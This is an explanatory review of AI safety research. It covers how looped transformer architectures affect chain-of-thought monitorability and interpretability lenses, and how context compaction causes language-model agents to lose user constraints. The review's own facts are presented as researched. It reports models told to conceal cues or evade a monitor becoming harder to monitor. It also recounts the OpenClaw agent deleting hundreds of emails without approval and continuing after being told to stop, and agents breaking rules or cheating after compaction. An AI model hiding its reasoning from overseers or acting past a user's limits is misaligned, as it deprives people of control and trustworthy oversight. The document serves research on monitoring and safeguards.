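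Extra loops do not always make a model much more accurate. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* reports Huginn's scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, Huginn's score rose from 3.11 percent with 4 loops to 4.93 percent with 32, then levelled off. When it could write out its steps, it scored at least 24.87 percent. Huginn had apparently not learned to use its loops to work through the problems silently.

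Ouro also gains little from loops beyond its usual four. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang ran it with eight loops, which doubled the larger version's effective depth to 384. Its average success rate on eight tasks rose only from 76.1 to 77.0 percent. This comparison does not show how much the first four loops contribute. It may also understate what a model trained with eight loops could do, because Ouro was trained with at most four.

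### Whether more loops hide more

The same experiments tested whether extra loops make the written reasoning harder to monitor. The eight tasks came from *MonitorBench*. In five of them, the monitor looked for a cue that presented the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, the cue was an added condition. Wang and colleagues ran two sizes of Ouro on the same questions with 4, 6 and 8 loops and compared the monitorability scores.

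The score fell on three tasks when the prompt told the model to conceal the cue. The table shows the results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops | Success rate, 4 and 8 loops | Tokens written, 4 and 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54.0%, 49.0% | 10,276, 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.4%, 59.3% | 7,082, 7,432 |
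| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64.2%, 56.7% | 7,693, 8,033 |

The score also fell on these three tasks when the prompt warned the model about a monitor and told it to evade detection, but it barely changed on the other five.

The model wrote slightly more with eight loops than with four, so shorter reasoning can't explain the decline. Worse performance doesn't explain it well either, since the model did better on the science questions while becoming harder to monitor. Across all tasks, both models and both instructions, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change in monitorability and the change in either length or success rate. With only 32 comparisons, though, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

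In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five students to five chapter titles, and the user's guess was correct. With four loops, the model's reasoning mentioned the guess 22 times and included open discussion of how to reach the same answer without seeming to rely on it. With six loops, the reasoning mentioned the guess six times, as a check on the model's own work. With eight loops, the model gave the same answer without mentioning the guess in its reasoning.

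The deeper model may have solved the puzzle without needing the guess. The score partly adjusts for this by lowering the expected number of mentions when the model often succeeds without the cue. Alternatively, extra loops may have made the model better at following instructions, including the instruction to hide something. That would still matter to an overseer, but it is a different problem from a model that stops explaining itself because it no longer needs to write.

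Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size, number of layers or effective depth. Nanbeige runs 22 layers twice. Without an instruction to conceal the cue, its average monitorability was 81.4 percent, compared with 67.2 to 76.9 percent for the others. With that instruction, it scored 78.8 percent, and only one of the six scored higher. These results show no sign that looped models are generally harder to monitor. But the comparison includes only one looped model, with only two loops, and the models differ in their training data, so Nanbeige might have been even easier to monitor without the loop.

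A September 2026 forum report by Kuhn, Westover and a co-author has a less reassuring title, *Deep recurrent models are less robustly CoT-monitorable than normal CoT models in a setting*. According to Wang and colleagues, the report studies looping through post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Wang and colleagues took finished models and changed only the number of loops during the test, so Ouro had no chance to learn how to use its extra loops or what it no longer needed to write down.

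Post-training can teach a model both, so looped models could be as easy to monitor as other models today and become harder to monitor after further training. A developer who adopts looping will almost certainly train the model with the loops in place, so the study that uses post-training is closer to practice. But that study's title claims a result for only one setting, and neither study shows what would happen in a frontier model.

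### A lens for every loop

If a looped model writes less, an overseer might try to read its activations instead. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested whether the J-lens still works on Ouro and Huginn, and compared them with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer, which gives Ouro 192 layers and Huginn, with 16 loops, 68. They could then calculate the lens in the usual way, from 1,000 prompts.

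Both looped models had something like the J-space, with concepts that the researchers could read and that influenced the answers. But a lens aimed at the end of the network, as in Anthropic's work on Claude, did not reveal these concepts. In Ouro, it showed only punctuation during the first three loops. When Wang and Reid made a separate lens for the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop on.

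They traced the problem using the sentence "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which implies Italy without naming it. In Qwen, the lens could carry the idea of Italy across 39 layers. In Ouro, it could do so within a loop but not from one loop to the next, although both loops represented Italy. The vector as a whole was preserved better between loops in Ouro than across the 39 layers in Qwen, so a general measure of similarity would have missed the failure.

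The likely cause is Ouro's training, which required it to be able to produce a word at the end of every loop, not just the last. Each loop turns its conclusions into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back into its own internal code. Ouro therefore rebuilds the workspace in each loop instead of carrying it over.

An overseer can read the model's most likely word at the end of each loop using just the ordinary output step. At the ends of the first three loops, that word already matched the model's final choice up to 92 percent of the time. It is still less informative than a written token, because the next loop receives the whole vector, including anything the word leaves out.

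Huginn's training rewarded only the final output. It carries content forward through all 16 loops, but a lens can read that content only about two loops ahead. Huginn receives its original input again in every loop, and Wang and Reid found that it keeps recomputing the content from that input rather than holding it in a store. Lenses made for different loops are almost identical if they are made to read the same number of loops ahead, so an overseer could reuse one lens throughout.

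### Edits that do not last

The difference between the two models matters even more for ablations and swaps. Suppose an overseer removes a suspicious concept from Ouro's second loop to see whether the answer changes. The third loop will tend to reconstruct the concept, so the answer may stay the same, and the overseer could wrongly conclude that the concept didn't affect it. To get a valid result, the overseer has to remove the concept in every remaining loop too.

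In Huginn, an edit works only within about two loops of the point it is meant to affect. Editing only those last loops was as effective as editing every loop. Earlier edits fade as the model recomputes the edited content.

The models also differed in what they could report. Huginn could put a concept it had computed itself into words in 98 percent of cases, but it failed in all 97 attempts to name a concept the researchers had inserted. Ouro could name inserted concepts. A test that relies on insertion would therefore wrongly suggest that Huginn can't report the internal states it produces itself.

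An overseer using the lens on a looped model therefore needs to know where the loops begin and end, how many there are, and which states the developer trained to be readable. If the lens finds nothing, that means little until someone has checked that it can read states at that point in the model. The choice of method can also mislead, as in one of Wang and Reid's tests, where removing one direction had no effect but removing ten did.

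Simpler tools, such as linear probes, have a different weakness. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Linear probes scored perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. The probes had probably detected the leak, so their perfect scores were not evidence that they could read the model's reasoning.

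### The conjecture about GPT-6 Astra

These small models drew more attention after The Information reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra has a looped architecture similar to Huginn's. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article also said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning legible. The looped architecture remains unconfirmed. Understanding AI treats it as fact, while draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still called Astra "reportedly" looped in December.

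Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much the models could loop, but it neither confirms nor rules out looping, since a 32-layer model looped twice is as deep as an ordinary 64-layer model. The suggestion that Astra has three or four loops is a guess based on this statement.

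Astra's behaviour is weak evidence that it is a looped model. It can do far more without written reasoning than its predecessors, as a looped model would, but there are other explanations. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. They link control over the written reasoning to reinforcement learning and training on text from other models instead. If they are right, a loop might help explain why Astra writes less, but not why it controls its reasoning so well.

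*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra loops only a little and that OpenAI considers the damage minimal. It still argues that monitorability fell further than the growth in capability would predict. The unexplained part of the decline is a reason to ask OpenAI for details of the architecture, but it does not show that a loop caused it.

People also disagree about how reassuring Pachocki's limit is. Experiments on open-weight models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers would double the length of the problems a model can solve without writing. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the problems about six times as long. The researchers had little confidence in the exact figure, and reusing layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Joey Yudelson's rough estimate is more reassuring. He calculated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice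 as good at evading monitors in a test of covert sabotage. Experts on circuit complexity told Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low, and he considers a limit in the hundreds worthless.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries more that developers will next increase the number of loops. A developer cannot easily add layers to a finished model, but it may be able to add loops with little or no further training, if the model can use them. Huginn could run with 64 loops. Ouro gained little beyond four, which suggests that this won't work for every design, and it is unknown whether it would work for Astra.

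Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* describes tests that could replace some of this guesswork. A model would do an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and researchers would measure how often monitors catch it. Developers could test models with different architectures this way and publish the results. They could test a looped model at each number of loops it can run.

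## What a language-model agent keeps when its memory is full

A language model starts each call with only its weights and the text in its context window, so an agent that works for hours depends on what its software puts back into the window. Once compaction has replaced most of what the agent has read with a summary, the agent must continue from the summary.

### Working memory and long-term memory

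Two proposals from 2023 shaped the usual design of agent memory. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA), by Sumers, Yao and colleagues, borrowed terms from psychology and older programs such as Soar. An agent's working memory holds what it needs for the current decision, and its long-term memory stores past events, facts and skills. The agent retrieves information from long-term memory as needed and writes new information to it.

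MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues, copied the way operating systems move data between a small, fast memory and a large disk. The context window serves as the fast memory and an external database as the disk. The language model calls functions to search the database or save notes there. When the window is nearly full, the software warns the model to save anything important, then removes the oldest messages and leaves a summary of them. Coding agents keep much of their long-term memory in ordinary files.

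### One token in 80

Suppose an agent has to speed up a booking website. It makes 40 tool calls that return 8,000 tokens each, or 320,000 in total. The software then prompts the model to write a 4,000-token summary, and the agent continues from that. The summary has room for an average of 100 tokens per result.

Early in the session, the user told the agent not to touch the payment code. Later, the agent tried storing search results for reuse, found that customers saw outdated prices, and undid the change. It also measured the search page's loading time at 412 milliseconds.

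If the summary omits the loading time, the agent can measure it again. A wrong figure is worse, because the agent has no reason to check it. The failed attempt is harder to recover, since the agent removed the code and may have left no trace of it in the files. The agent might try the same idea again and this time overlook the outdated prices. The user's instruction exists only in the conversation. If the summary omits it, the agent can't learn from the code that it should avoid the payment system, and the next summary will be based on a history that already lacks the instruction.

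### Training an agent to take notes

Most agents write these summaries because a prompt tells them to. A model can also learn through reinforcement learning what to keep. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained models to read documents much longer than their 8,000-token window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps a memory of 1,024 tokens, which it replaces after each chunk:

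m_k = write(q, c_k, m_(k−1))

Here q is the question, c_k is the current chunk and m_(k−1) is the previous memory. After the last chunk, the model answers using only the question and the memory.

During training, the model attempts each question several times. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for attempt i is its advantage over the average:

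A_i = R_i − mean(R)

If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Every memory the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training reinforces useless notes along with useful ones. Only over many attempts does training reinforce the useful notes more.

The table compares the larger MemAgent model with a model of the same size whose developers adapted it to million-token context windows.

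| Document length in tokens | MemAgent, correct answers | Long-window model, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80.5% | 60.2% |
| 112,000 | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| 896,000 | 75.8% | 0% |
| 3.5 million | 71.1% | Not tested |

On the longest documents, MemAgent rewrote its memory about 700 times, and its score fell by only nine percentage points. But the test questions were generated by the same procedure as some of its training data, which gave it an advantage at every length. It was also given the question at the start, so it could look for relevant facts. An agent that has to remember an instruction about payment code has no such guide to what it should keep, because the instruction may seem irrelevant until the agent is about to break it.

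In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to search for answers to several questions in one task. At each turn, the agent writes an internal state that combines notes with reasoning, and the software deletes older turns but keeps the original task. The agent is rewarded only for correct answers, but the deletions force it to carry forward anything it will need. It trained on two questions at a time and was then tested on up to 16.

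| Questions per task | Correct answers, MEM1 | Largest context, MEM1 | Correct answers, model twice the size | Largest context, model twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 640 tokens | 0.73 | 1,560 tokens |
| 8 | 1.87 | 801 tokens | 1.55 | 4,470 tokens |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1,040 tokens | 0.57 | 3,840 tokens |

With 16 questions, MEM1 gave 3.5 times as many correct answers as the larger model, using about a quarter of the context. But the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 35 percent to 12 percent. Doubling the number of questions from 8 to 16 added only 0.1 correct answers. A limit of 20 turns may be partly responsible, since it allowed little more than one search per question.

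Newer systems learn to make other decisions about memory. The agent in *MemHarness* (2026) learns whether to use a retrieved memory unchanged, adapt it or reject it. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) trains a separate memory agent, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, to decide when to remind the acting agent of something. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that methods such as MemAgent optimise individual memory decisions without explicitly modelling their long-term effects.

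### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of emails without asking. Yue said the inbox's size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

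Meta's AI alignment director told the OpenClaw agent to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended the program. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message, but she had worded her orders differently. Afterwards, the agent wrote a rule into its persistent memory file, which survives compaction. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, the rule requires the agent to present a plan and get approval before any bulk action.

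The explanation depends largely on Yue's own account. She had tried to remove all instructions that told the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all. The loss of her first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a follow-up message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the user's constraint in 75 sessions, and 28 of these ended in deletions (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the constraint survived (8 percent). When the user repeated the constraint immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The sessions came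 from 20 random seeds and five wordings of the follow-up message, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent tests.

### How often summaries drop a rule

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different user constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The methods they tested kept 17 percent of the constraints on average, and two kept almost none. They also tested GPT-5.4-mini on longer histories, where the rate ranged from 6.7 to 98 percent depending on the setting. Constraints survived much more often when the history was short. In a separate test on constraints people had written in real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

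Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. In 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, the next summary preserved 81 percent of 269 user constraints. The gap is plausible because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and, in two of their three main settings, joined separate conversations. The two groups also used different judges and kinds of constraint.

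The loss rate varied widely by type of instruction. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and that it can continue without instructions about what not to do.

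In another test, agents had to recreate a program from a working copy and its documentation. They were told not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. The models were prompted to include constraints that should persist in their summaries, but they often omitted them.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
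| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

Across the models, an average of 0.9 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. The models differed widely in what they dropped, so part of this increase may reflect which models compacted most often. Cheating began before the first compaction, so the experiment does not show that losing the rules caused it.

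These losses don't always lower benchmark scores. For the two models with windows of about a million tokens, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to performance. The objective never changed and the agents' work remained on disk, so they could reread most of what they needed. Saving the full history to a file the agents could reopen did not improve scores either.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how compaction affects behaviour by giving seven models a rule, a long stretch of work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it with the full history in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30 percent of cases. Chen used a tight word limit for the summaries. In a separate comparison, the violation rate rose from 7 percent with a 300-word limit to 28 percent with a 15-word limit.

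Compaction mostly weakened rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emails to outside addresses. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as keeping private data confidential. The models had presumably learned those norms in training and didn't need the summary to restate them.

### Reading the notes and editing them

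Memory notes are easy to monitor because they are short, persist across many actions and are written before the actions they might influence. In the booking example, a monitor could read 4,000 tokens instead of 320,000. Right after compaction, the notes are also close to a true bottleneck, because the model can no longer see the text they replaced.

Chen tested this dependence in one model, GLM-5.1, by editing its summary. The model broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also committed no violations when given a long history without compaction, so length alone did not cause the failures.

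Chen also gave models summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of trials with its own summaries and in 53 percent with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen attributes the failure to the model that writes the summary, but the model that reads it also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules in 33 percent of trials and DeepSeek itself did so in 93 percent. Each figure comes from only 15 trials.

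*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports a similar result for a reinforcement-learning agent that is not a language model. The agent carries a fixed-size summary, and its decisions change when researchers clear, transplant or block that summary. Its memory therefore controls its behaviour, but this does not mean that a person could read the memory.

Language-model agents can also ignore their notes. The MemHarness agent rejected 56 percent of the memories it retrieved in a simulated online shop, compared with 9 percent in simulated household tasks. When researchers made small factual changes to the situation linked to a memory, rejections in the household tasks rose from 0.6 to only 6.4 percent. In the remaining cases, the agent used the memory unchanged or adapted it. Reading the stored notes is not enough to predict whether the agent will use, adapt or reject them. *Large Language Model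 Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) alters the stored experience of four kinds of agent to test whether they use it.

An agent can also act on recent messages or on what its model learned in training. In 81 sessions that Chen checked with several judges, agents broke the rule in 40 percent of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary kept it. A missing rule is therefore a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict what the agent will do next. It is more reassuring when the summary keeps the rule, although in the inbox experiment this did not always prevent deletions.

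The easiest way for a monitor to use this is to compare the user's instructions with the summary before the agent continues. The instructions show what the summary should contain, whereas a monitor that checks written reasoning for hidden motives has no such reference. The original history stays available if the software keeps a complete log after removing the text from the model's window.

Wang and colleagues automated part of this work with a small model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list of constraints. The list retained more than 90 percent of the constraints, and the agents chose the compliant option on 93 to 96 percent of test questions. Chen's simpler method protects the rule from compaction and adds it back afterwards. It used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in his main tests.

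Trained memories may be harder to check because a reward that depends only on correct answers doesn't keep the notes readable, which is also true of written reasoning. In a system with a separate memory agent, the monitor also needs to see the reminders that agent sends, since the acting agent may never receive most of the notes.

### Whether the store is a global workspace

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is correct, language agents are already conscious or developers could easily make them so. They mean conscious experience, unlike the neuroscientists who limit their claims to access. They assume that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of.

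The argument depends on what the theory requires. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues proposed four conditions: specialised modules that can work in parallel; a limited-capacity workspace with selective attention; broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules; and attention that depends on the workspace's current state, so the system can consult modules in turn.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some of these requirements are too strict. If a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, they think the person would become conscious of much more rather than lose consciousness, so a small capacity can't be essential. They also think a conscious person would stay conscious if given an extra module that sends information to the workspace but receives none back, so the broadcast need not reach every module.

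They also ask what consciousness is useful for, and answer that it helps a system pick out important information, form a coherent view of the world, coordinate its modules and correct errors. These functions require attention and some processing within the workspace, but not a fixed limit on its size. They argue that existing language agents come close to meeting this standard, and that simple changes to their architecture would be enough to meet it.

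Language agents have something like state-dependent attention, since the contents of the context window influence which file or tool the model consults next. But an agent can read from a store without any competition or broadcast. A tool result usually enters the window because the model called that tool, without competing with other results. A note in a file reaches another process only when that process opens the file, and in a simple coding agent one model does nearly all the reading. Compaction adds a limit and some selection, but it doesn't broadcast what it keeps to other processes.

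This objection applies to ordinary agents even if capacity is irrelevant to consciousness. It is weaker against a design like Shang's proposal, in which several modules compete to post information and all receive the result. The thought experiment about ten thousand items also starts with a person who already has selection and broadcast, so it cannot show that a large store would be enough without them.
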